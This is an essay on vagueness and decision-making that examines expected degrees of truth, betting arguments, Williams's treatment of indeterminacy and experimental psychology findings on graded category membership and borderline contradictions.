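Williams (2010), in *Supposition and desire in a non-classical setting*, states the rule in a general form:

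*b*(*q*) = the sum, over all *w*, of *c*(*w*) × the degree of truth of *q* in *w*

Here *w* stands for a possible state of the world, *c*(*w*) is its probability, and *b*(*q*) is how strongly a rational agent believes the statement *q*. If every degree of truth is 0 or 1, *b*(*q*) is the probability of *q*. If the agent is certain of the facts, we get Smith's view that we should be half confident in a half-truth. The agent should then be 0.7 confident that the coral ball is red, even though it knows everything about the ball's colour.

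Averaging makes the exact degrees matter even when there is only one condition. If we square the degrees, the coral ball's degree falls to 0.49, but the bag's expected degree falls only to 0.61, so the agent should bring the bag. When the agent could see everything, no such relabelling could change its choice of a red ball. The objection from artificial precision therefore applies again under uncertainty.

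### Bets that pay in proportion to truth

One argument for averaging comes from betting. Suppose we measure how strongly someone believes a statement by the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that she considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. In the classical case, she is safe from Dutch books if and only if her prices satisfy the laws of probability.

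Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, gave a general proof that also covers various non-classical logics. With degrees of truth, a bet on "this ball is red" pays £1 multiplied by the degree to which the sentence is true, so it pays 60p if the ball is orange-red and the sentence is true to degree 0.6. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, explains that with such bets a person is safe from Dutch books if and only if her prices are the expected degrees of truth under some assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world.

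In the bag example, suppose the agent would pay 50p for a bet that the ball is crimson and 30p for a bet that it is orange-red, but values a bet that it is red at 75p instead of 68p. A bookmaker sells the agent the bet on "red" for 75p, then buys from the agent the bet on "crimson" for 50p and six-tenths of the bet on "orange-red" for 18p. The agent is now 7p down. If the ball is crimson, the agent wins £1 on "red" and owes £1 on "crimson". If it is orange-red, the agent wins 60p and owes 60p. If it is blue, nobody pays anything. The agent loses 7p in every case.

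Williams describes a parallel result about accuracy. If someone's beliefs are not expected degrees of truth, some other set of beliefs would be closer to the actual degrees of truth whatever the facts turned out to be.

Both arguments depend on how we think a partly true statement should be treated. A bookmaker could refuse to pay anything on a borderline ball, and then the only safe price for a bet that the coral ball is red would be zero. She could also cancel the bet and return the stake. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, lists rival views about what to believe when we accept that a statement is indeterminate. Perhaps we should disbelieve it, suspend judgment, or be half confident in it. The theorem doesn't help us choose between half confidence and disbelief, because it holds for either if the bets pay out to match.

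The choice of combination rule matters less. Milne's *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions* applies Paris's method to any logic in which the degree of "A and B" plus the degree of "A or B" equals the degree of A plus the degree of B. This includes the logics that combine degrees by the minimum, the product or the Łukasiewicz rule.

### Jeffrey's decision theory with degrees

An agent also needs a way to get from beliefs to actions. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of an action is the average desirability of the ways things could go if the agent performed it, weighted by how likely they are. Williams extends this to statements that are partly true:

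*D*(*p*) = the sum, over all *q*, of *b*(*q* given *p*) × *D*(*p* • *q*)

*D*(*p*) is the desirability of a statement *p*, such as "the agent brings the bag". The degrees of truth of the statements *q* must add up to 1 in every possible state of the world. The degrees of "the ball is red" and "the ball isn't red" do so if the degree of a negated statement is 1 minus the degree of the original. *p* • *q* means "*p* and *q*", and its degree must be the product of the degrees of *p* and *q*.

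The rule for "and" has to multiply degrees because Williams's method for suppositions multiplies them. To suppose that the ball in the bag is red, the agent multiplies the probability of each possibility by the degree to which the ball would be red. This gives 0.5 for crimson, 0.18 for orange-red and 0 for blue. The agent then divides each result by the total, 0.68, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again, with about 74 per cent for crimson and 26 per cent for orange-red.

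The minimum would give strange results here. Suppose the agent knows that a ball is red to degree exactly 0.5. Under the minimum, "the ball is red and it isn't" also has degree 0.5. Dividing that by the degree of "the ball is red" gives 1, so an agent who supposes that the ball is red would be certain that it is both red and not red. Using the product instead gives 0.25 divided by 0.5, or 0.5.

Even with the product, the agent is only half confident that the ball is red, supposing that it is red. We could avoid this by taking the supposition to rule out every possibility in which the ball is less than fully red. Williams doesn't dismiss that approach but calls it very strong, since it would rule out a ball that was red to degree 0.99999.

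To check the equation, we can set each ball's value to the degree to which it is red. If the agent brings the bag, the average value is 0.894 supposing the ball is red. Supposing it isn't red, the average weights the orange-red ball by four-tenths of its probability and the blue ball by its full probability, which gives 0.225. Weighting the two averages by 0.68 and 0.32 gives 0.68, the bag's expected degree.

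So maximizing expected degree is a coherent aim once someone has supplied numerical degrees, but other aims are coherent too. If the speaker had no use for an orange-red ball, we could set its value to 0, and the same equation would give the bag a desirability of 0.5. Williams says the extension shows only that such decision theories are available, not that this one is right.

### What is partial satisfaction worth?

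Williams says that an agent "fetishizes" a statement if the only good thing for the agent is that the statement be true. The desirability of an action is then the agent's belief in the statement given the action, which is the statement's expected degree of truth. But the formal definition makes an outcome worth 1 supposing the statement is true and 0 supposing it is false. The orange-red ball is partly red and partly not, so it would have to be worth both 1 and 0. We therefore have to assume separately that the ball is worth 0.6, because this doesn't follow from the agent caring only about redness.

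The assumption is false for some speakers. Suppose a speaker asks for a small ball. The agent can bring the 8-centimetre crimson ball, which is small to degree 0.7, or a sealed box. The box has a 70 per cent chance of containing a 4-centimetre ball. Otherwise it contains a beach ball, which isn't small at all. Both options have an expected degree of 0.7.

If the speaker wants to drop the ball into a toy with a 5-centimetre hole, a ball slightly too big for the hole is worthless. If she wants something for a toddler to roll across the floor, an 8-centimetre ball is nearly as good as a 4-centimetre one. We can give a fully satisfactory ball a value of 1 and a beach ball a value of 0.

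| What the speaker wants the ball for | Value of the crimson ball | Value of the box | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To drop through the hole | 0 | 0.7 | Box |
| To roll across the floor | 0.95 | 0.7 | Crimson ball |
| A purpose for which value equals degree | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |

An agent that maximizes expected degree treats all three speakers alike. It would do better to maximize the expected *value* of the degree, using a function that assigns each degree its value to the particular speaker. We could find that function by offering her boxes that have different chances of containing a fully satisfactory ball. If she is indifferent between the crimson ball and a box with a 95 per cent chance, the crimson ball is worth 0.95 to her.

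A degree theorist could define the degree of truth as the number we get in this way, which would automatically make value equal to degree. The crimson ball would then be small to degree 0 for one speaker and 0.95 for another, even if they agreed completely about its size and how well "small" describes it.

The same issue arises when an instruction asks for as many things as possible. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, imagines a bower bird for which the value of a situation is the number of blue things in it. The bird can peck to the right to create one clearly blue thing, or to the left to create two borderline ones. If each thing counts in proportion to how blue it is, two things that are blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2, which is better than the 1 added by the clearly blue thing, while two that are blue to degree 0.4 add only 0.8. Someone who thinks that borderline statements are not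 true would count neither borderline thing. These ways of counting give the same total when there are no borderline cases, so "as many blue things as possible" doesn't settle which to use. Adding up degrees also has the awkward result that a hundred pebbles, each blue to degree 0.02, would be worth twice as much as one bright blue feather.

### Value as the chance of meeting a target

We can also treat the value of a degree as a probability. Suppose the speaker will be content if and only if the degree of satisfaction reaches some target, and the agent doesn't know the target. The value of a degree of 0.7 is then the chance that the target is 0.7 or lower. That chance is 0 for the speaker with the 5-centimetre hole, whose target is certainly 1, and 0.95 for the speaker with the toddler. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance is 0.7, so the value equals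 the degree.

This works for any expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) pointed out in *Expected Utility Without Utility* that we can read the expected utility of a gamble as the probability that it does better than another, independent gamble. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extended the idea to Leonard Savage's theory in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*. Savage's axioms, a standard justification for maximizing expected utility, also imply that we should choose the action most likely to meet an uncertain target.

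As with the thousand equally weighted cut-offs, we can read a ball's degree of "small" as its chance of falling below an unknown cut-off. An agent that maximizes the expected degree of "small" will therefore make the same choices as one that believes in a hidden cut-off and maximizes the chance that its ball falls below it. An epistemicist could happily build such an agent. But the equivalence isn't evidence that the cut-off exists, since the numbers would be the same if it didn't.

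The target also has to be independent of the agent's actions, and in the playroom it might not be. After seeing a beach ball come out of the box, a speaker may be more willing to call an 8-centimetre ball small. The agent could then raise its chance of meeting her target by showing her beach balls first.

### Alpha and the Cabinet

With the sealed box, the agent takes a risk because it doesn't know what is inside. It is less clear whether a borderline case should count as a risk at all. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined a machine called the Cabinet. A person called Alpha goes in, and a person we call Omega comes out. The machine disrupts Alpha's life just enough to make "Alpha is Omega" a borderline statement.

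In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) adds a broker who makes Alpha an offer before he goes in. If Alpha invests a small sum now, Omega will be rich. If Alpha rejects the offer, he can spend the money on a farewell party. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself.

| | Value if Alpha is Omega | Value if Alpha isn't Omega | Average at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 | 0 |
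| Reject | +10 | −90 | −40 |

If the machine had a 50 per cent chance of killing Alpha and otherwise left him unharmed, he should clearly invest. A degree theorist can say the same about the Cabinet. If "Alpha is Omega" is true to degree 0.5, Alpha can weight the two columns equally, just as he would with even chances. Investing leaves him 90 better off if he is Omega and 10 worse off if he isn't, so he should invest whenever the degree is above 0.1.

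Williams develops an alternative for people who reject both degrees of truth and hidden boundaries. On some ways of making "the same person" precise, Alpha is Omega and should invest, but on others he isn't and should reject the offer. Alpha may do anything that is best on at least one of these ways. He picks at random, giving each action a probability equal to the share of ways on which it is best. If the shares are equal and many copies of Alpha face the offer, about half will invest. Williams argues only that a reasonable theory could support this inconstant behaviour, not that it is the right response to vagueness in general.

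*Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams 2011) describes a patch of colour in a bag. The patch is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline red. If a borderline patch is red to degree 0.5, the expected degree to which the patch is red is 0.75. On Williams's view, an agent should either count the borderline shade as red and be certain that the patch is red, or count it as not red and be 0.5 confident. Neither option allows a confidence of 0.75. A buyer who wants only red things could therefore pay full price or half price for the patch, but not three-quarters of the full price.

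Williams applies this to a patient on the border between life and death. The options are an expensive treatment, a cheaper but less effective one, and doing nothing. The figures below are only illustrative, and they allow for the other patients whom the money could have helped.

| | If the patient is alive | If the patient is dead | Average at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | 100 | −60 | 20 |
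| Cheap treatment | 80 | −10 | 35 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the doctors don't know whether the patient is alive, and the chances are even, they should choose the cheap treatment. They should also choose it if it is half true that the patient is alive and they treat that like an even chance. On Williams's view, however, they may not choose the cheap treatment when it is borderline whether the patient is alive, because it isn't the best option on any way of making "alive" precise. They have to choose between the expensive treatment and none at all.

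### Should an agent compromise?

Compromise is often right under ordinary uncertainty, and Williams accepts this. In a well-known example, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. If we block the right shaft, all ten survive, but if we block the wrong one, all ten die. If we do nothing, one miner dies. If we have no idea where the miners are, we should do nothing, even though we know that blocking one of the shafts would have been better. This compromise protects us against being wrong about where the miners are. When a patient is borderline alive, there is no such fact to be wrong about, so one may wonder what the cheap treatment is meant to protect against.

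A degree theorist can answer that compromise has another purpose here. If the patient is partly alive, the reasons to treat partly apply, and a moderate treatment may suit those reasons better than an extreme one. Speakers often accept this in ordinary cases. For example, someone who asks for a warm room and a low bill may be happiest with a fairly warm room and a fairly low bill.

Choosing at random also gives too little weight to the stakes. Suppose the broker offers to make Omega a billionaire for the price of a sandwich. Investing is still best on only half of the ways of making "the same person" precise, so half of the Alphas would refuse. A degree theorist would have all of them invest. She can also promise that the agent will always make the same choice in the same situation, which most people who give instructions would probably like.

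Choosing at random can cause trouble when an agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the deal. Cancelling would leave him with +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't. Either choice is permissible on its own. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he is 5 worse off than if he had never invested, whether or not he is Omega. Two independent random choices would leave a quarter of the Alphas in this position. Williams therefore requires Alpha to stay consistent. After investing, he must set aside every way of making the words precise on which investing was a mistake. An agent that maximizes expected degree needs no such rule, because at even chances cancelling averages −45 and keeping the investment averages 0.

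Adam Elga found a harder problem. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a little extra, worth 1, to decide in five minutes instead of now. Whatever Alpha then does, he will be better off for having waited. But he knows that he will choose at random, so waiting has an expected value of 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't. Investing now is worth 100 if he is Omega, and rejecting the offer now is worth −90 if he isn't, so waiting seems wrong either way. In one of Williams's several replies, Alpha assumes that he will act rationally later. If the words are made precise in a way that makes him Omega, he expects to invest, so waiting is worth 101. If they are made precise in a way that doesn't, he expects to reject the offer, so waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now the best option either way.

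The repair doesn't apply if Alpha tosses a coin, because the outcome of a coin toss isn't a rational choice. So tossing a coin is still forbidden, even with the extra payment, although Alpha may choose at random himself with the same chances. Williams finds this result "both intriguing and puzzling" but sees no argument that it is wrong.

Williams's theory has some support from how people talk about borderline cases. Suppose there are 99 borderline shades between red and orange, and a hundred equally weighted places for the cut-off. Someone who sees the 91st shade by itself has a 9 per cent chance of calling it red. But someone who has gone through the series in order and called the first 90 shades red has set aside 90 of the cut-offs, and has a 90 per cent chance of calling the next one red. This fits the pressure people feel to keep saying "red" in a sorites series. But Williams concedes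 that the figures may be too high near the end of the series. People who finally switch to "not red" also tend to take back their last few answers, and the theory doesn't explain why.

The case for treating a half-truth like a half chance depends largely on whether one already believes in degrees of truth. If one does, the treatment is simple and gives stable choices. If one doesn't, one can still count the ways of making a word precise, but needs a further reason to treat their shares as probabilities when acting. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams rates the degree view as the most promising of the non-classical approaches surveyed there, but leaves the matter open.

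### Two kinds of partial belief

Stephen Schiffer's idea of vague partial belief was one inspiration for Williams's theory. Ordinary partial belief is uncertainty about the facts, and it follows the laws of probability. Vague partial belief is the ambivalence we feel about a borderline case even when we know all the facts. Schiffer told Williams, though, that vague partial belief should not make people act inconsistently.

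Ordinary and vague partial beliefs combine differently under "and". Suppose the agent has an ordinary partial belief of 0.5 in each of two unrelated statements. Its partial belief that both are true should be 0.25. If the two beliefs are vague partial beliefs instead, Schiffer thinks its partial belief in both should be 0.5, because being borderline in two respects doesn't make us any more doubtful than being borderline in one.

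MacFarlane raised the problem of how to combine uncertainty with ambivalence about vague cases. The agent's belief that the ball in the bag is red is partly uncertainty about which ball it is and partly ambivalence about whether orange-red counts as red, so neither the rules for uncertainty nor the rules for ambivalence apply to it on their own. The two are also mixed in "The ball in the bag is crimson, and the coral ball is red", where the first half is uncertain, with a probability of 0.5, and the second is vague, with a degree of 0.7.

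One answer is to use the expected degree of truth. If the ball in the bag is crimson, the whole statement is true to degree 0.7, and if it isn't, the statement is wholly false. Since the probability that it is crimson is 0.5, the expected degree is 0.35 under any t-norm. The calculation keeps probabilities separate from degrees of truth until the last step, when it averages the degrees.

That step loses information, because a half-true statement and a statement with an even chance of being wholly true both get 0.5. MacFarlane has proposed representing an agent's state of belief by a graph instead of a single number. The graph could show, for each degree, the probability that the statement is true to at least that degree. The line for "the ball in the bag is red" would stay at 0.8 up to degree 0.6 and then at 0.5 up to degree 1. The line for the coral ball would stay at 1 up to degree 0.7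 and then drop to 0. The area under each line is the expected degree, which is 0.68 for the bag and 0.7 for the coral ball.

The difference in shape matters if the agent can open the bag. It has a 50 per cent chance of finding the crimson ball, which it should then bring. Otherwise it can still bring the coral one. The expected degree of satisfaction from looking first is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so the agent should look unless looking is too much trouble. Examining the coral ball more closely would not raise the expected degree.

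## Do people's graded judgments measure degrees of satisfaction?

In the playroom example, the degrees for "red" are stipulated and those for "small" come from a straight line chosen for convenience, so neither set is measured. An agent that is supposed to maximize such degrees needs better ones, and the obvious source is the people who use the words.

A researcher could ask people to rate how well "small" fits a ball, say from 1 to 7, and rescale the answers so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1. She could ask a group of people whether the ball is small and take the share who say yes. Or she could ask one person the same question many times and count how often he says yes.

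The proportion of people who call something "small" will match the proportion of occasions on which one person does so if everyone's cut-off for "small" varies between occasions in the same way. If each person has a fixed cut-off of their own, the proportion may be 0.6 across the group but 0 or 1 for each member. A rating will match either proportion only if people happen to use the scale to report it, which they haven't been asked to do.

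### Is a parachute a vehicle?

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students twice, some weeks apart, whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, for example whether an apple is a fruit. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category. The first group agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about things of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers. According to a summary quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, they changed 22 per cent of their answers for intermediate items and under 3 per cent for clear ones.

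For "a parachute is a vehicle", 52 per cent of the answers were yes, and 30 per cent of the students changed their answer. Nobody would have changed if every student had held a settled view, and about half would have changed if every student had answered at random with a 52 per cent chance of yes. The actual figure fits neither case. It is what we would expect if 60 per cent of the students were in effect tossing a coin and the other 40 per cent had made up their minds, though other mixtures would fit too.

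The psychologist James Hampton makes the same point with a similar example in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* (2007). He warns that if 60 per cent of people say that chess is a sport, we should not conclude that it is a sport to degree 0.6, because the figure could reflect individual hesitation, firm disagreement between people, or both. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, people disagreed with one another more than they contradicted their own earlier answers.

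People can also change their answers because they change their criteria. Somebody might call chess a sport one week because it is competitive, then say the next week that it isn't one because it involves no exertion. Verheyen, White and Égré, in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, tested 60 students on 132 pairs in two sessions and again found frequent inconsistencies. A conference summary, *Revealing Criterial Vagueness through Inconsistencies* (2019), attributes several of these to students using different criteria in the two sessions.

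The reason someone wavers matters if they are giving instructions. Someone who wavers over whether an 8-centimetre ball is small has one standard, and the ball roughly meets it. If someone wavers between two criteria for "sport", chess may fully meet one and not meet the other at all. Both people might say yes half the time, but only the second has an ambiguity that a question could clear up.

### Some odd numbers are better examples than others

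Ratings seem to avoid some of these problems because each person can express a degree directly. But in *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found that people also give graded ratings for sharply defined concepts. They rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although they know that a whole number is either odd or not.

We therefore can't infer degrees of truth directly from ratings. If we could, "447 is odd" would be less than wholly true, and an agent told to name an odd number would have a reason to say 3 every time. Redness and smallness may still have degrees, but the result shows that people would give graded ratings even if they didn't, so the ratings alone are no evidence that a statement can be partly true.

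The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith also wanted to separate typicality from membership. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are fully birds. They added that a perfect red apple may be an even better example of a red apple than of an apple. We could keep raising its typicality by adding more descriptions that fit it, such as "round" and "shiny", but its degree of membership can never exceed 1.

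Hampton replies that two measures can behave differently and still depend on the same thing. He compares them to the notes on a piano. Above some point, every note is clearly high, yet each is higher than the last. In his threshold model, both typicality and membership depend on how similar a thing is to a category's prototype, a mental summary of what its members are like. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership starts to rise at one level of similarity, *L*, and reaches 1 at another, *H*. Hampton gives a sample formula for a similarity of *S*:

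Degree of membership = 2 × ((*S* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*))² from *L* to the midpoint

Degree of membership = 1 − 2 × ((*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *L*))² from the midpoint to *H*

A thing a quarter of the way from *L* to *H* has degree 0.125, one halfway has 0.5, and one three-quarters of the way has 0.875. The curve is flat at both ends, so the degree doesn't change abruptly where the borderline cases begin. Robins and penguins are both beyond *H*.

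The model fits much of the evidence. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, compared typicality ratings with the share of yes answers for 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, from 17 categories, and found that an S-shaped curve was a very good first approximation to the relation between them. Hampton concedes that the theory doesn't cover concepts with explicit definitions, such as odd number. White hair and home baking make someone a more typical grandmother, but whether she is one depends only on whether she is the mother of a parent. He maintains that most everyday concepts have no such definition, and that similarity can still determine membership in those.

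That seems a reasonable reply for "red" and "fruit", but it means we can't infer the degree of membership from a typicality rating without knowing where *L* and *H* are. If people rate one ball 5 out of 7 for "red" and another 6, both may be past *H* and equally good answers to "Bring me a red ball". We need the yes-or-no judgments to find out whether they are.

Even the order of the ratings can be misleading. In an earlier analysis, Hampton found systematic departures from the curve. Unfamiliar things got lower typicality ratings than their membership would predict. A thing's appearance tended to affect its typicality more than its membership, while the reverse tended to hold for its underlying nature. Hampton also describes an experiment by Lance Rips in which people imagined a round object halfway in size between the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza. Across this and similar cases,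 63 per cent of answers put the object in the category that varies more, here pizza, but when people were asked which category it was more similar to, 69 per cent of answers favoured the other one.

Hampton explains this by saying that categories have different thresholds, and that something has to be very similar to a quarter to count as one. That makes the theory consistent with the result, but an agent that compared similarities across categories would still choose the wrong label. Rips's result is also fragile, because later researchers found the discrepancy only when people thought aloud as they decided.

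Osherson and Smith also raised the worry about artificial precision, and challenged anyone to justify a figure of 0.85 instead of 0.91. Hampton answers that a scholar could have said the same about heat before thermometers existed. People could tell that one thing was hotter than another and that wax melted or water boiled, but exact temperatures would have seemed like nonsense. He admits that psychology doesn't yet have a theory of measurement that would give distances on the scale a meaning. The analogy is a reason not to rule out such a theory, but an agent that has to multiply or average degrees already needs one.

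### Metallic containers, tiles and mushrooms

If people's ratings measured degrees of truth, one of the combination rules should predict their ratings of a whole description from their ratings of its parts. Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno tested this in 1979. They asked people how far various objects were metallic, how far they were containers, and how far they were metallic containers. Neither the minimum nor the product of the first two ratings adequately described the third.

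In 1980, Zimmermann and Zysno asked people to judge tiles on two aspects of quality and on their quality overall. People let a strength in one aspect make up partly for a weakness in the other, which no t-norm allows. Zimmermann and Zysno proposed a rule that lies between "and" and "or". For two conditions with degrees *x* and *y*, it gives:

(*xy*)^(1 − γ) × (1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*))^γ

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compensation the rule allows. The rule is the product when γ is 0 and a rule for "or" when γ is 1, where a high degree on either condition is enough. Unlike an average, the rule gives a scarlet beach ball a score of 0 whenever γ is below 1, because the ball isn't small at all.

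Of the balls compared earlier, A was red to degree 1 and small to degree 0.5, and C was red to degree 0.8 and small to degree 0.64. With γ at 0.5, the rule gives A a score of 0.71 and C a score of 0.69, so the agent should bring A. C scored higher under the product, and A scores higher under this rule only if γ exceeds about 0.24. The choice therefore depends on γ, which somebody has to estimate from people's ratings, and an estimate that works for tiles may be wrong for balls.

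The tile experiment may not have tested how people understand "and". Someone who judges a tile's overall quality may be thinking about how useful it would be, and a very strong tile that fits slightly badly may be useful enough. The statement "this tile is strong and fits well" could still be no truer than its less true half. Similarly, people asked how well "small red ball" describes a ball could, without noticing, rate how pleased they would be with the ball instead.

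Hampton's experiments used yes-or-no categorization and raise a different problem. He asked six groups about items such as a castle, a phone box and a tent. One group decided which were buildings, another decided which were dwellings, and the others judged combinations such as "dwellings that are buildings" and "buildings that are not dwellings". People often put an item in a combined category more readily than the answers about the simple categories should have allowed, because under any t-norm, and under probability theory, the degree of a conjunction can't be higher than the degree of either part.

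The result for "or" was even clearer. Nobody counted a mushroom as a fruit, and 60 per cent counted it as a vegetable, but everyone counted it as belonging to "fruits or vegetables". Since "a mushroom is a fruit" has degree 0, every standard rule for "or" gives the combined statement a degree of 0.6, and probability theory gives the same number. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because everyone agreed that mushrooms aren't fruit. Hampton suggests that people merged the two categories into a broader one, roughly what a greengrocer sells.

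A degree theorist could call this a mistake in logic, but a speaker who asks for "some fruit or vegetables" probably means something like the kind of food a greengrocer sells, and would be happy with mushrooms. An agent that calculated a degree of 0.6 from the separate degrees for "fruit" and "vegetable" would then underestimate how well it had satisfied the request.

### "He is tall and not tall"

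Self-contradictory descriptions give the sharpest test because the theories disagree so much about them. For a borderline case, "he is tall and not tall" can be true to degree 0.5 under the minimum rule, but it is always wholly false under Edgington's verities.

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up, whose heights ranged from about 1.63 to 1.98 metres. For each man the students judged four statements, in random order, by ticking "true", "false" or "can't tell". Most of the disagreement was about the man in the middle, who was about 1.80 metres tall.

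| Statement about the 1.80-metre man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

If the share of "true" answers is the degree of truth, "He is not tall" should have degree 0.54 by the usual rule for "not", but it gets only 0.25. "He is tall and not tall" should get at most 0.25 under any t-norm, but it gets 0.45. Counting each "can't tell" as half a "true" widens this second gap, since the limit rises to 0.29 and the actual figure to 0.52.

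Of the 34 students who accepted "he is tall and not tall", only one accepted both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". Eleven rejected both, so they apparently thought the whole sentence was true even though each half was false.

Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by how people interpret each other in conversation. A vague word has a strong reading, on which it applies only if it applies under every way of making it precise, and a weak reading, on which one way is enough. Listeners prefer the strong reading because it is more informative, so they deny both that the middle man is tall and that he is not tall. But "tall and not tall" could never be true of anyone on the strong reading, so listeners switch to the weak reading, on which it correctly describes a borderline case.

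If this is right, the sentence around a vague word can change how people read it. The figure an agent collects for "tall" alone may differ from what "tall" contributes to a longer instruction, whichever rule the agent uses to combine the figures.

An epistemicist might say that the students didn't know where the cut-off for "tall" was. Bonini and colleagues argued for such a view in 1999. They asked some Italian speakers for the smallest height that would make "he is tall" true, and others for the largest height that would make it false. The averages were about 179 and 166 centimetres. Bonini and colleagues took the gap to show that people believe in a cut-off, don't know where it is, and would rather withhold a word than apply it wrongly.

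Alxatib and Pelletier reply that people who were merely ignorant should often have ticked "can't tell", and few did. Cautious people should also have rejected a contradiction. Hampton describes another study, in which people could call a case "intermediate" and then give a reason. Their reasons were evenly divided among ignorance, ambiguity and a lack of precision in the category. People pleaded ignorance mostly about biological categories, such as birds, where there may well be a fact they didn't know.

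### Agreement above the halfway mark

Alxatib and Pelletier's students could answer only "true", "false" or "can't tell", so a student who thought a contradiction half true had no clear way to say so. In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) let people give graded answers. His 149 students saw seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. In the first pair the shapes were as far apart as the screen allowed, and in the last they touched. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 for "disagree" to 7 for "agree". One version of the sentence was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square."

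The average rating was just above 2 at both ends and rose to 4.1 for the third pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, 4.1 is 0.52, close to the maximum of 0.5 that the minimum rule allows for a contradiction. This match comes from averaging over people who disagreed about which pair was borderline, so it supports fuzzy logic less than it appears to. If one student gives the third pair a 7 and the fourth a 1, and another does the reverse, both pairs average 4 although neither student gave a 4.

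When Ripley took each student's highest rating instead, the average was 5.3, or 0.72 on the scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the students reached 6 or 7, and 7 was by far the most common peak. Relabelling the degrees wouldn't help the fuzzy logician with the students who chose 7, since a degree of 1 would stay 1.

The results also count against the view that people's ratings report verities. If that were so, students should rate a contradiction 1 for every pair, but only 14 students answered that way. About half, 76, gave ratings that rose to a peak and then fell.

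Ripley argues against two explanations of the agreement. The first is that "near" changes its meaning halfway through the sentence, as "you" does when a speaker turns from one listener to another. Students agreed just as much with "The circle both is and isn't near the square", where "near the square" occurs only once. The second is that the sentence is an idiom for "it's a borderline case". Ripley replies that somebody would have to explain how the idiom arose, and why four different wordings, including "neither is nor isn't", worked equally well. He favours two other explanations. Either the standard for "near" can shift while a person evaluates the sentence, even though the word's meaning stays the same, or such contradictions are true. Ripley defends the second view elsewhere, but then he has to explain why the students didn't agree completely.

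A fuzzy logician could say that people sometimes give a 7 to express full agreement that something is half true. That may be right, and it would reconcile the ratings with the minimum rule. But a 7 could then stand for a degree of 0.5 or of 1, so an agent could no longer use ratings to tell the two apart.

Other researchers have tried to predict the numbers without assuming that people combine degrees of truth. Égré proposes that people have a noisy impression of a man's height and compare it with a personal criterion, which shifts when the question is whether he is "clearly tall". The model predicts when people accept "tall and not tall", as well as when they accept each part separately. Blutner, Pothos and Bruza, in *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*, extend Alxatib and Pelletier's analysis with a form of probability borrowed from quantum theory. Both accounts allow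 people's answers to be graded without using degrees of truth.

### Voters with a fixed level of scepticism

Hampton suspects that when people judge how far a word fits, they consider how comfortable they would be using it that way, which depends on their estimate of how many other speakers would accept it. Those speakers rely on similar estimates, so the consensus that everyone is estimating consists partly of other people's estimates.

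The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes voting semantics, which defines a statement's degree of truth as the proportion of voters who accept it. This definition gives the rules of fuzzy logic only if each voter has a fixed level of scepticism.

To see how the extra condition works, suppose the voters' levels of scepticism are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A voter with level *s* accepts a simple statement if its degree of truth is at least *s*. If a ball is red to degree 0.8 and small to degree 0.6, then 80 per cent of the voters accept "red" and 60 per cent accept "small". Everyone who accepts "small" is lenient enough to also accept "red". So 60 per cent accept "red and small", which is the minimum of the two degrees, and 80 per cent accept "red or small", which is the maximum.

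If voters accepted "not red" whenever they didn't accept "red", nobody would accept both, and "red and not red" would have degree 0. To recover the fuzzy rule, we can have sceptical voters be stricter about negative statements too. A voter with level *s* then accepts "not red" only if 1 minus the degree of "red" is at least *s*. For a ball that is red to degree 0.7, the most lenient 30 per cent accept both "red" and "not red", the most sceptical 30 per cent accept neither, and the rest accept only "red". "Red and not red" now has degree 0.3, the minimum of 0.7 and 0.3.

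The students in the line-up experiment didn't vote like this. Fewer of them accepted "he is not tall" than "he is tall", so on this model everyone who accepted the first should also have accepted the second. That means 25 per cent of the students should have accepted both, but only 3.9 per cent did. Those who accepted the contradiction should also have accepted each half of it, but only one of them did.

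Fixed levels of scepticism explain people's judgments better when the items differ along a single scale. Hampton and his colleagues asked people to judge pairs of colours between blue and purple. If someone calls the bluer colour purple, they should call the more purple one purple too, and people broke this rule only eight times in nearly 6,000 trials. But in an unpublished study of borderline members of ordinary categories, Hampton found that people's judgments of two items were practically independent. More people count a tomato as a fruit than a pumpkin, so if people had fixed levels, everyone who accepted a pumpkin would also accept a tomato, but independence means that some accept only the pumpkin.

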